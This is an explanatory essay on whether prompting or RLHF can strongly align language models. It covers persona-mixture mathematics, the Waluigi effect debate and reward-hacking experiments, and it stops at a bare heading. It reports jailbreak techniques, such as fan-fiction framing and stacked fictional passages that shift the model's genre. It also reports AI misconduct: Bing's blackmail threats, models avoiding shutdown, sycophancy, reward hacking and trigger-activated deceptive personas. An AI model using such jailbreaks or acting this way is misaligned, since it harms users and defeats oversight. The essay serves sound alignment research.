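# Can a Large Language Model Be Strongly Aligned by Fine-Tuning or Prompting?

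## To early 2023: a language model as a distribution over characters

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions helpfully and refuse harmful requests. The original text includes every kind of author and character, including swindlers, bullies and the murderous computers of science fiction, and a good predictor must be able to continue text in any of their voices. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether further training or a well-chosen prompt can make such a model reliably good or only make its bad characters rarer.

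"Good" is loosely defined. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. "Strong alignment" has no agreed definition, but the relevant sense in this dispute is good behaviour on every input, not only on average.

### Why predicting text means modelling its authors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, w₁ … wₙ, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end, and repeats. A base model is trained only to predict the next token, and its training objective has no term for people, goals or truth.

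Prediction nevertheless depends on who is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text that promises the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so facts about root vegetables are little help in predicting the next line. It helps more to guess what else a person with that belief would believe.

Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors (type A) believe one set of propositions, a third (type B) believe a different set, and a third (type O) believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has one author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them without labelling the authors. Of the articles that the network then produced, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted type B, and 36% fitted only type O. Most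 articles were therefore consistent with one of the two sets, although the network's output as a whole was not. A simple linear classifier, applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token, identified the author type of unseen articles with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for type A articles, the network produced type A propositions 89% of the time.

Real text is much messier, so the evidence from real models is weaker. The best evidence in Andreas's survey comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, models gave true answers about 38% of the time. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose to 58%, and when the prompt contained conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. Neither of these prompts contained any information about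 the questions, so the implied author made the difference, and the models could give more true answers than they did by default. Still, 42% of the answers were wrong even under the professor's name, and Andreas claimed only that models capture small parts of an author's beliefs and goals.

In September 2022, a few months before that paper, a writer using the name janus published a broader version of the idea in *Simulators*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It distinguishes the simulator, the model as a general rule for continuing text, from the simulacra, the characters and things that appear in the text. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) restates the essay's central claim, the "prediction orthogonality hypothesis", that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, pursued with any degree of success. If that is right, skill at prediction guarantees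 neither a good character nor a bad one.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the game of twenty questions to explain why one should speak of a distribution over characters rather than a single character. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it by asking yes/no questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but a chatbot with nowhere to write the object down only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, sees the object revealed and has the chatbot generate that reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. On their account, many characters likewise remain possible at any point in a conversation, and each new line rules some of them out. They add that this describes the chatbot's behaviour and does not require the network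 to contain anything like a list of characters.

### The mixture, and what a prompt does to it

The picture has a simple mathematical form. Call each character that the model can reproduce a persona, and write the probability of a text x as a weighted sum:

P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + … + wₖPₖ(x)

Here Pᵢ(x) is the probability that persona i would write x, and wᵢ is that persona's prior weight, its share before the model reads a prompt. The weights add up to one, and statisticians call such a weighted sum a mixture. Andreas's encyclopedia was built as a mixture with three equal weights. For a model trained on the internet, the formula is an idealisation, and the personas can be divided in many ways. For the arguments about alignment, two groups, good and bad, are mostly enough.

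A prompt c changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

new weight of persona i = wᵢPᵢ(c) / [w₁P₁(c) + … + wₖPₖ(c)]

Conditioning on c raises the probability of the personas that were more likely to write c and lowers the probability of the others. With two personas it is easier to work in odds, because the new odds are the old odds times the ratio of their probabilities of writing c.

Suppose a model's distribution contains only two personas, an honest adviser with weight 99% and a swindler with weight 1%. If the prompt contains a line that the swindler is 50 times as likely to write as the adviser, the odds on the swindler rise from 1:99 to 50:99, and its weight rises to about 34%. A second line of the same strength raises it to about 96%. One line that favoured the adviser 50 to 1 would instead have cut the swindler's weight to about 0.02%. However many lines have favoured the adviser, the same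 number of equally strong lines favouring the swindler restores its original 1%. A persona's weight drops to exactly zero only if that persona could not have written the text at all, and a swindler can write nearly anything an honest adviser can. The argument known as the Waluigi effect relies on this last point.

The context includes the user's words and the model's own earlier replies. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain the behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In February 2023, users reported that it had threatened them with blackmail or declared its love. The designers' prompt can describe the intended character only briefly. As a conversation goes on, newer text adds to that description or overrides it, and the rejected lover and the rogue AI are both stock characters in the training data. On this view, the model has no real self to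 uncover, and a user who extracts a threat has brought out another role that the base model could play all along.

### Making an assistant with a prompt

The easiest way to get a base model to act as an assistant is to have it continue a document in which an assistant is already talking with a human. Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, placed fourteen fictional conversations between a human and a polite, accurate AI, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's question. Two of the researchers had written the conversations ad hoc, before any of the tests existed. The assistant never refuses a dangerous request in these conversations, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, as one would expect if the prompt had selected a kind of character and not merely a list of actions.

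The effect grew with scale across models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). According to an automatic detector, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt but less with it. On programming tests, the prompt made small models do worse but slightly helped the two largest. Askell and colleagues thought the prompt was a useful baseline but did not expect it to produce fully aligned behaviour. They worried, among other things, that a prompt might only get the model to imitate some blend of what was in its training data, for example by sounding honest without being honest about its own abilities.

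They also distinguished prompting from fine-tuning in a way that matters for the mixture picture. A prompt C leaves the model's parameters unchanged and conditions its predictions on C, giving P(X|C), the probability of a text X given C. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of texts, changes P(X) itself. If the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, the model will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list isn't especially likely to predict 64 right away, although it picks up the counting pattern quickly when a list begins. Fine-tuning can still have a similar effect to prompting. In what the team called context distillation, they trained a model without the prompt to match the predictions of the same model with the prompt, and it did about as well on many of their tests. Human raters slightly preferred the version with the actual prompt, choosing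 it about 53% of the time.

### Making an assistant by training

Commercial assistants rely on post-training, which covers all training after the base model. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce text that the reward model scores highly.

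Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out where this last step leads. If reward were all that counted, the best possible model would put its entire probability on the single text with the highest reward, and repeat it for ever. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Write π₀ for the base model, π for the new one, r(x) for the reward of text x, and β for the weight of the penalty. Training then maximises

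average of r(x) under π − β · D(π, π₀)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log[π(x)/π₀(x)] over texts drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and otherwise positive. The optimum is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is a rearrangement. Putting the formula for π\* into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · D(π, π\*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π\*.

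This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood. This kind of training therefore also reweights the distribution, but it acts on texts and not directly on personas. A persona's new share is its old share times the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the texts it would write, rescaled so that the shares add up to one. Within each persona, texts with higher rewards also become more likely. The swindler therefore becomes rarer, and he is somewhat milder when he does appear.

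An exponential is never zero, so as long as rewards are finite, every text that was possible for the base model is still possible at the optimum. In the example above, suppose the swindler's reply earns a reward 10 points lower than the adviser's, with β = 1. Training then divides the swindler's odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and his reply comes up about once in 2.2 million times. If a user then supplies lines that each favour the swindler 50 to 1, and the reward gap after such a prompt is still 10, four lines make the swindler's reply nearly three times as likely as the adviser's. With β = 0.1, this takes 27 lines. Nobody has measured a real assistant's odds in this way, and later critics of the picture reject the assumption of a steady 50 to 1.

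Korbak and colleagues also describe a rule that does remove texts. If a chatbot must never curse, one can set the probability of every text with a curse in it to 0 and rescale the rest, which keep their relative probabilities. Such a rule needs a test that recognises every bad text. That is feasible for a list of swear words, but much less so for bad advice or a subtle lie. In practice, developers use a learned reward model instead, which Korbak and colleagues note is only a proxy for what people want, with errors that training can exploit.

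The formula describes an end point that actual training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, and treats the formula as only suggestive of what happens in practice. There is also some doubt about whether a heavily trained model still simulates many characters. Shanahan and colleagues confined their account to base models and said it was unclear how fine-tuning affects it, while Bereska and Gavves argued that RLHF turns the simulator into an agent with its own goals. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) still defend the persona view. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they hold that post-training mainly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, from those the base model can already play, though they are unsure how complete an explanation this is.

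### Three standards of alignment

Whether a very small but positive probability counts as failure depends on what one is asking of the model.

The ordinary-use standard requires bad behaviour to be rare for the inputs users normally give. An assistant that answers as the swindler once in 2.2 million replies would meet it for most purposes, though a service that sends a billion replies a day would still produce about 450 bad ones.

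Under the worst-case standard, no input that fits in the context window (the text the model can take in at once) may bring out the bad behaviour. The same assistant fails this standard after four hostile lines. With β = 0.1, it fails after 27 if the window is long enough to hold them, so whether an assistant meets the standard depends partly on the length of its window.

The tamper standard requires the good behaviour to survive further training of the weights by someone else. In the idealised mathematics, one more round of training undoes RLHF. If the assistant is trained with the reward's sign reversed and the same β, and the penalty is now for moving away from the assistant rather than the base model, the two exponentials cancel and the optimum is the original base model, including the swindler. Experiments have to determine how much data and computing this takes with a real model.

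People who disagree about whether a model is aligned often have different standards in mind. Most of the tests Askell and colleagues ran concern ordinary use, and they put off adversarial testing until they had an aligned baseline. The theorem Wolf and colleagues published in April 2023 concerns the worst case. Two people may agree on the facts even if one calls RLHF a success because the model hardly ever threatens users and the other calls it a failure because a determined user can still get it to make a threat.

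## March 2023: the argument that a good character brings its opposite with it

Cleo Nardo's LessWrong essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) starts from the point that honest text never quite rules out a swindler. It then argues for a much stronger claim, that training a language model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. Waluigi is the spiteful counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games, and Nardo calls the intended character a luigi and its hidden opposite a waluigi. The essay also claims that a chatbot that has turned into a waluigi stays one, and that RLHF cannot remove deceptive waluigis. A reader can accept any one of these three claims and reject the others.

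### The anti-croissant chatbot

A developer who wants a chatbot that dislikes croissants could write the opening of a dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one. Bob agrees that they are terrible and boos France. Alice tells him that he loves bacon and eggs, and Bob answers that a full English is the only breakfast for a patriot. The user's question then becomes Alice's next line, and the model writes Bob's reply.

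Someone who read this on the first page of a novel might doubt that Bob hates croissants. Nardo's first impression was of a story about a tyranny that polices breakfast, in which Bob tells the police what they want to hear and will lead an uprising by the last chapter. Bob could also sincerely hate croissants, as a character in a romantic comedy or an advert. The text fits both readings, so on the mixture view both versions of Bob contribute to the next line. The waluigi in this story is more a rebel than a villain, but a model playing him would be rebelling against its developer's rules and might harm real people.

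Adding a line that says Bob is sincere does not settle the matter. Nardo gives the example of Jane, whom a prompt describes as perfectly honest, with an IQ of 9,000 and an unlimited computer. On the internet, such characters appear mostly in bad fiction, where geniuses make stupid mistakes whenever the plot needs them. Jane should therefore give worse answers than a character described as merely smart and honest. Opening with an assurance that the story is completely true does not help, because the model can discount that line like any other in the story. Nardo did not test this, as one reader complained. The Professor Smith result in Andreas's survey supports only the milder claim that a plausible description improves the answers. The main dispute became whether developers can control what kind of document the model is continuing, and so rule out that it is a novel.

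### Why the opposite should be close at hand

Rules tend to appear where people break them. People are more likely to discuss pink elephants on a forum that bans the topic than on most other forums, and a country with a law against motorbike gangs probably has such gangs. A model trained on such text learns that prohibitions and violations go together. Nardo argues that it then extends the pattern to rules that were not in its training data.

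This is partly right. The rule does make violations more likely than they are in a forum where pink elephants never came up, but it doesn't follow that violations are more likely than obedience, or more likely than they would be in the same forum without the rule. The argument also applies better to prompts than to training, because a prompt usually states its rules in words, whereas RLHF only scores answers.

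Nardo next argues that a developer who has specified the luigi has already supplied nearly all the information needed to specify the waluigi. A character can be written as a list of traits with a number for each. ChatGPT, for example, might be polite (+0.8), politically liberal (+0.4), smart (+0.3), deceitful (−0.2) and racist (−0.7). Defining politeness or deceit takes a great deal of information, but a plus or minus sign takes one bit. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a thing, K(waluigi | luigi) is much smaller than K(waluigi).

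Nardo thought that the correct measure was −log₂ P(X), where P(X) is the weight that the model gives to character X. Suppose an honest assistant has a weight of 1 in 1,000 in the base model, and an impostor who for now behaves identically has a weight of 1 in 100,000. Picking out the impostor from scratch takes log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A prompt that rules out everybody except these two leaves the odds at 100 to 1 in favor of the honest assistant. The impostor's weight is now just under 1%, so picking him out takes about 6.7 more bits.

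In that sense the prompt has made the impostor about a thousand times easier to reach. But the assistant is still 100 times more likely than the impostor, and the prompt has removed all the open scoundrels. If they had a combined weight of 5%, the prompt has cut the total weight of bad characters from 5% to 1%. So one can accept the reasoning and still think that the prompt improved the chatbot.

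One commenter called the essay's framing bizarre, largely for this reason. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to be nice, which made meanness harder to elicit but not impossible, and the remaining cases attracted attention because they were rare. The same commenter doubted that turning a good character into its opposite takes so little extra information. Measured in the model's own tokens, the words that make a character evil can take up between a fifth and a third of a short prompt.

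Stories also pair heroes with villains, but the villain is usually a separate character. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita are kind, love dogs and want a family, and from this a viewer can guess that someone cruel who wants fur will appear. A model trained on enough novels can make the same guess. This pairing makes it more likely that a villain like Cruella De Vil will enter the story, but Nardo's argument depends on the less common plot in which the hero was the villain all along.

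Several readers proposed training a wicked chatbot and then triggering its flip to goodness. If the effect were only a matter of flipping signs, this should work as well as the reverse. Nardo replied that a character introduced as only pretending to be harmful would still do plenty of harmful things. Others said that stories rarely redeem a deceiver without a long build-up, though one reader listed several that do redeem a villain, including *Megamind* and *Despicable Me*. So the ease of flipping a sign does not explain why characters should turn from good to bad rather than from bad to good. That depends on storytellers' habits and on the fact that impostors have a reason to imitate honest people, while the reverse is seldom true.

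### Whether the bad character takes over for good

Nardo conjectured that waluigis are absorbing states, which a process can enter but never leave. At every line there is some chance that Bob praises croissants, because he may secretly love them. A single such line removes the luigi for good, since a sincere hater would never say it. No line can remove the waluigi, who may say anything the luigi would say as cover. Nardo concluded that a long enough conversation therefore ends with a waluigi.

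The essay's argument included the chance of a slip at each step but left out that each step without a slip makes later ones less likely. Commenters found this mistake with a toy example. Suppose the good character always says A, the bad one says A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of one half. Each A doubles the odds in favor of the good character. The first B comes at step one with probability 1/4, at step two with probability 1/8, at step three with probability 1/16, and so on, for a total of 1/2. Half of all conversations therefore never contain a B, however long they run.

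For a perfect Bayesian, the weights do not change on average. The good character's weight starts at 1/2. After one step it is 2/3 with probability 3/4 and zero with probability 1/4, so its average is still 1/2. Nardo accepted this and called the original argument "sloppy".

A real model can process only a limited stretch of text, which partly restores the claim. Suppose its window covers the last ten steps. After ten As, the odds on the good character are 1,024 to 1, so the bad one has a weight of 1/1,025. That weight can't fall any lower, because each new A pushes an old one out of the window. The chance of a B at the next step therefore stays at 1 in 2,050, so a B will eventually appear.

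The commenter who worked this out also assumed that the bad character, once exposed, says only B, so the window always contains a B and the model never recovers. Without this assumption the result is much weaker, because the model can recover. An exposed character who still says A half the time will eventually say ten As in a row, which takes 2,046 steps on average, and the window will then contain no B. In the long run the model spends about half its time in each condition, as the even prior would suggest.

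The results depend heavily on the length of the window and the bad character's habits. The table assumes that the weights start even and that every step in the window has been clean.

| How often the bad character slips | Clean steps in the window | Weight he still has | Chance of a slip at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| every second step | 10 | 1/1025 (about 0.1%) | 1 in 2,050 |
| every second step | 100 | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 1 in 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
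| once in 1,000 steps | 1,000 | about 27% | 1 in 3,700 |
| once in 1,000 steps | 10,000 | about 0.005% | 1 in 22 million |
| only after a trigger | any number | 50% | none until the trigger comes |

A character who misbehaves half the time will almost certainly do so early, so a short run of clean behaviour nearly rules him out. One who misbehaves on average once in 1,000 steps would produce 1,000 clean steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If he and a character who never misbehaves start with equal weight, his weight after those steps is 0.37/1.37, or 27%. Clean behaviour is no evidence against a character who misbehaves only after a trigger that has not yet appeared.

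Nardo fell back on this last case, arguing that training had presumably eliminated the characters who slip half the time, leaving those who were deceptive from the start, each triggered by a different phrase. The danger remains, but the earlier prediction no longer follows, because a long conversation is riskier than a short one only if it is more likely to contain the trigger. No amount of good behaviour could refute this version of the claim. Nardo also withdrew the word "inevitable", since a model can get stuck in other ways, for instance by repeating one word for ever.

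The surviving claim was that the good character's weight grows slowly and can fall again, whereas the bad one's can jump to nearly 100% in a single token and stay there. Even this claim assumes that good characters never say bad things. One reader objected that fiction is full of gruff but kind men. Suppose the good character says B once in 100 steps and the bad one still says it half the time. A B then multiplies the odds on the bad character by 50, but each A afterwards nearly halves them, so six As more than cancel the increase. Nardo granted that a rude line leaves the good character some weight but guessed that this weight was small. He added that a good man posing as a rebel will still give out forbidden information.

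### Whether reinforcement learning removes an impostor

RLHF selects characters by their answers. Some of the pro-croissant Bobs know they are being watched, so they lie and give the anti-croissant answers that the raters want. Nardo concluded that RLHF keeps them along with the Bobs who sincerely oppose croissants.

The formula that Korbak and colleagues derived leads to the same conclusion. If an impostor and an honest character write the same texts in training, they earn the same rewards, so training neither lowers nor raises the impostor's odds relative to the honest character's. Nardo's further claim, that RLHF was probably making a catastrophe more likely, would require those odds to rise.

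Training reduces the share of an impostor who sometimes slips, but only slightly. Suppose he slips once in 1,000 replies, each slip lowers the reward by 10 points, and β = 1. His share falls by about a tenth of one percent relative to the honest character's, while his slips become 22,000 times rarer, or about one in 22 million replies. In the situations that training covers, then, he keeps almost all of his share but his bad behaviour nearly disappears. One commenter made the same argument without the formula, saying that training penalises each waluigi roughly in proportion to how often he strays, so some lose less than others but none of them benefits.

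Another commenter asked how training could benefit a character that never appeared in it. A chatbot that acted like a luigi during training and later ranted about toaster ovens would also have been rewarded, but nobody worries about that character. If it behaved just like a luigi throughout training, no update strengthened it relative to the luigi. Anyone who says that RLHF makes deception worse must therefore explain how it strengthens deceptive characters more than honest ones.

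A defender of Nardo's claim compared fine-tuning to killing the characters who misbehave in a group of a thousand. The rest see this and become deceptive to survive. The reply was that fine-tuning adjusts a single network in small steps, and that this network contains no separate characters who could watch each other die.

A third reader proposed a more mechanical explanation, in which part of the network produces good behaviour when some internal quantity X is positive and bad behaviour when X is negative. If X is positive throughout training, training strengthens this connection without ever testing negative values, and an unusual prompt could later make X negative. The reader had tested parts of this idea. A small agent trained to balance a pole became incompetent when an extra input moved far from its training value, and the right prompt could push certain neurons in a small GPT-2 model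 from slightly negative to positive. Someone pointed out that incompetence is not the opposite of competence, since an agent that lets the pole fall is not skilfully knocking it over. The proposer called the idea a conjecture and had no complete example from a model trained with RLHF.

### Sydney and the other evidence of 2023

Nardo's main evidence that waluigis are permanent came from the previous month's reports about the Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. In a published list of its bad conversations, Nardo saw the chatbot repeatedly turn rude or rebellious but never turn back. The theory predicts this pattern because rude people are sometimes polite, but polite people are never rude.

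A list of bad conversations is a poor sample for this purpose, since people save the ones that go wrong. Readers also found exceptions in which Bing went back to stock apologies and the user had to coax it into misbehaving again. In Nardo's best example, an argument about when the film *Avatar* was showing, the user never tried to steer the chatbot back to being helpful.

ChatGPT was even harder to keep in a bad role. Nardo had written a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its developer's rules) in which rebels free a prisoner called Chad McCool from OpenAI's tyranny. A reader who tried it got instructions for hot-wiring a car, with a warning that this is illegal. When a character later in the story asked for something else forbidden, ChatGPT refused in its usual voice. Other readers reported the same pattern. One had an RLHF-trained model write the history of a fictional AI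 named VAUNT. VAUNT often conquered the world by force and then, about half the time, turned benevolent around the thirtieth event.

Nardo asked why anyone should assume that the Chad who refuses is a luigi, when he might be a deceptive waluigi pretending to be good again. A reader put the chance that he was a luigi at about 90%, because that explanation is simpler and fits nearly everything ChatGPT writes. The question also weakens the argument from Sydney. If a return to politeness counts as pretending, no transcript could show a chatbot leaving the bad state, so the lack of such a case in the Bing transcripts is not evidence that chatbots stay in it.

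Sydney is also weak evidence that RLHF makes chatbots worse. Readers suspected at the time that Bing's model had gone through less RLHF than ChatGPT, or none. If they were right, the comparison suggests that RLHF helps, since Bing's chatbot threatened its users while ChatGPT was hard to corrupt. Successful jailbreaks do show that bad characters remain available, and a chatbot that can be jailbroken fails the worst-case standard. But they don't show that training made those characters more available than they were in the base model. More capable models are also better at following strange prompts, which could make jailbreaks more effective even without a waluigi.

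The essay's only quantitative evidence is a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues. According to the summary that Nardo quotes, the models they tested expressed a preference not to be shut down and a willingness to coordinate with other AIs, and most such tendencies increased with model size and the number of RLHF steps. A commenter objected that the tests mostly asked the model to answer yes or no to whether it would say a given statement, so they cannot show a character collapsing over a conversation.

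The traits that RLHF aimed at also did not turn into their opposites. According to the same commenter, the paper showed that training raised agreeableness and conscientiousness, lowered Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism, and reduced the stated desire to self-replicate. Nardo also cited janus's observation that RLHF makes models fall into repetitive patterns. But the model in that case had not gone through RLHF, and its successor, which had, was less repetitive.

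Where training does encourage an unwanted trait, there are simpler explanations than a hidden opposite. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) notes that researchers have since observed leading models avoiding shutdown. According to the paper, the literature treats this as a side effect of pursuing a task, because a model cannot finish the task after being shut down. The paper also cites a finding that alignment training amplifies sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth.

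*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), citing Sharma and colleagues, traces sycophancy partly to human raters, who tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. Training meant to produce honesty therefore rewarded flattery. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) disputes that the models are seeking approval, because their internal activity looks more like conflict avoidance. Neither account describes the sycophantic model as a waluigi that got through training by behaving well.

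### Later tests of the narrow claim

A direct test would compare how much prompting it takes to make a base model and the assistant trained from it show the opposite of the trained property. Readers of Nardo's essay asked for this comparison in 2023, and one wanted the predictions registered in advance. The later work provides less direct evidence.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the Waluigi effect an empirical phenomenon and offers a formal mechanism for it. The paper treats a model's distribution as a combination of several personas and works out how constraining the whole distribution changes them. As evidence for the effect, it cites Nardo's post, other discussions and work on role-play prompts. None of these sources settles whether training made the opposite character easier to reach. The mathematics can explain how such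 an effect might arise, but the effect still has to be measured in an assistant.

The best experimental evidence concerns the idea that naming a vice makes a model more likely to show it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained several of Anthropic's models on invented documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a trick that defeats the purpose of the task. One set of documents described a Claude that never does this, and the other described a Claude that often does. Both sets used the relevant words about equally often, and neither contained an example of the behaviour. If the models learned mainly to associate prohibitions with violations, even the documents about the Claude that never hacks should have increased reward hacking.

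The documents about a well-behaved Claude reduced hacking in every model but the smallest, which had trouble staying on task anyway. In the largest model the rate of hacking fell from 4.7% to 3.5%, and in a version of Claude Haiku it fell from 4.1% to 2.9%. The documents about a badly behaved Claude raised the rates to 9.1% and 7.2%. So these models mostly came to behave more like the Claude described in the documents, although the reductions are small and Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

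One measurement moved the other way. After training on documents about the well-behaved Claude, the largest model reasoned about how to maximise its reward in 2.2% of cases, up from 0.5%, and Haiku did so in 0.3%, up from 0.1%. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of the documents discussed maximising reward, even if only to say that following the user's intent is the best way to do it.

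The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reported a result from Anthropic's later work that sounds more like Nardo's argument, but the model in that work learned to break a rule for reward. The researchers had first given it hints on how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on programming tasks. The narrow claim is about rules that a model is rewarded for keeping.

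## March 2023: the reply that prompts and training can fix the genre

Bob seems suspicious because his dialogue reads like the opening of a novel. In the comments on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, several readers replied that most text is not fiction. If a developer can fix the genre (the kind of document the model is continuing), plot twists should become rare, because forum threads and chat transcripts seldom have them.

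### Forum threads and novels

One commenter thought Nardo's argument proved too much. People in real conversations rarely turn out to have been acting a part, so a model that continues a real conversation should have fewer examples of hidden villains to draw on. The commenter suggested laying out the prompt as a forum thread and reported that this basically worked with ChatGPT, but gave no transcripts or numbers.

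Nardo agreed that a forum-log format raises the weight of forum dialogue. But a user can raise the weight of fiction just as easily by writing in that style, so the format does not protect against someone who wants the chatbot to misbehave. Nardo added that real forums have waluigis too, though less cartoonish ones. The discussion ended in agreement, and a participant concluded that trying to strongly align a language model is "futile".

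That conclusion depends on which standard is used. Most users don't want to turn the conversation into a novel, so a forum format could make bad behaviour rarer for them, which is enough to meet the ordinary-use standard. Nardo's rebuttal shows that a format anyone can imitate will not meet the worst-case standard. It leaves open whether developers could mark the genre in a way that users cannot imitate or outweigh.

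Some evidence suggested that small cues change the genre. Another reader found that ChatGPT responded differently when asked for a story, a realistic story or a true story. The "true" stories the reader checked were true, but the reader suspected that further questions might lead the model to make things up.

Nardo also used genre to explain why a jailbreak had failed. The reader who got instructions for hot-wiring a car, and then a refusal, had written a scene in which the rebels ask Chad to prove his loyalty twice in quick succession. Nardo thought this bad storytelling made the text look less like the fiction people post online, and so made ChatGPT more likely to drop the character. A better jailbreak would pass as fan fiction. Nardo admitted that this was mostly intuition. If it is right, keeping an assistant in a story takes some skill at writing fan fiction, which many people have.

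Other readers wanted to remove fiction, or at least stories about duplicity, from the training data. One of them acknowledged that a model that had never read about deceit might believe anyone who told it that the people of some country were tired of living and wanted a quick death. Someone else objected that waluigis also exist in real life, so the pattern would remain in the data even without the novels.

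### The assistant transcript as a new genre

Developers can also create a genre. In early 2023 the training data contained few conversations with helpful AI assistants, so a base model based its predictions of such conversations on other kinds of text. One commenter on Nardo's post expected the Waluigi effect to mostly disappear if developers trained models on transcripts in which the assistant recovers from small slips and never turns bad. The model would then learn that helpful AI assistants are a separate class of speaker and that the habits of human storytelling generally don't apply to them.

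If the transcripts include recoveries, in which an assistant is curt once and then apologises, a curt line no longer rules out the good character for ever, as Nardo claims a rude line does. An apology becomes a likely next line. Another reader noted that text produced through RLHF need not follow the pattern of stories, which may rarely turn a villain back into a hero.

The author pointed out a weakness in the same proposal. Sydney's conversations were by then on the internet, where later models would learn from them as examples of how AI assistants behave. Researchers tested this concern in 2025 and 2026 by changing the text about AI in models' training data.

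A second commenter described RLHF as adding a genre, the story of a user talking to a language model. In this genre, users sometimes ask for something inappropriate and the model says that it cannot help. There is only one character, and he never turns out to have been evil all along. On this view, the model has two layers of uncertainty, first about what kind of story it is continuing and then about who the characters are. A jailbreak would work when the user supplies so many of fiction's conventions that the model continues the text as fiction, even though it also looks like a transcript of someone trying to trick a chatbot. The commenter thought that this used to work on ChatGPT but had begun to fail.

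This commenter called the account a simplification, because adding a genre would not by itself explain why RLHF can make models repetitive. The account also assumes that a genre without visible betrayals has no hidden villains, but an impostor waiting for a trigger would produce the same transcripts.

Even fiction may be less dangerous than Nardo supposed. One reader pointed out that it tends strongly towards happy endings, but a happy ending for the story need not be one for the developer. Bob's uprising against the breakfast police is a happy ending, and a chatbot that follows that plot will break its rules along the way. Another reader stressed that a base model imitates authors, who invent the characters. Authors are less likely than their villains to reveal wicked plans, but they can reverse a character whenever they like, or have him wake from a dream, and most of them write somewhat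 inconsistent characters.

### The calculation with two levels

The mixture formula can include genre. Let w_g be the weight of genre g, v_ig the share of persona i within that genre, and P_ig(x) the probability that this persona would write text x in a document of that genre. Then

P(x) = Σ_g w_g · Σ_i v_ig · P_ig(x)

where the sums run over all genres and all personas. For a simple example, take two genres, fiction and assistant transcripts, and suppose that the model's character turns out to be a villain in 10% of fiction and in 0.1% of transcripts. These numbers, and all the others in the example, are invented.

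If a prompt leaves 20% of the weight on fiction and 80% on transcripts, the chance of a betrayal is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 2.1%. Nearly all of it comes from fiction. If training raises the weight of transcripts to 99%, the chance falls to about 0.2%, half of it from each genre. If a user then adds a passage that is 100 times more likely in fiction than in a transcript, the odds on fiction rise from 1:99 to 100:99. Fiction then has just over 50% of the weight, and the chance of a betrayal is about 5%.

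| Situation | Weight of fiction | Chance of a betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 20% | 2.1% |
| Prompt only, one fictional passage from the user | 96% | 9.6% |
| After training | 1% | 0.2% |
| After training, one fictional passage | 50% | 5.1% |
| After training, two fictional passages | 99% | 9.9% |

Training still helps in this example, since one hostile passage does less harm after training than before. But a second passage removes almost all of the benefit. To keep the chance at 0.2% despite one such passage, training would have to raise the weight of transcripts to about 99.99%, and each further passage of the same strength would require making fiction another 100 times rarer. Capping the length of conversations limits how many passages a user can add. One commenter noted that Microsoft's limit of six replies for Bing worked partly this way, by returning the chatbot to its starting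 point.

However well the developer fixes the genre, the chance of a betrayal can't fall below 0.1%, the rate within transcripts. It can't exceed 10%, the rate within fiction, unless that rate rises. In practice a user would also raise that rate by choosing a story about a rebellion.

The two-level formula is the old mixture with each persona listed once for every genre, at a weight of w_g × v_ig. The earlier rule therefore still applies, and a villain's weight reaches zero only if he could not have written the text. A developer might get the most from a single cue by ruling out fiction, which would rule out all of its villains together, but this works only if there is a cue that fiction could not contain.

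### Why a prompt cannot certify itself

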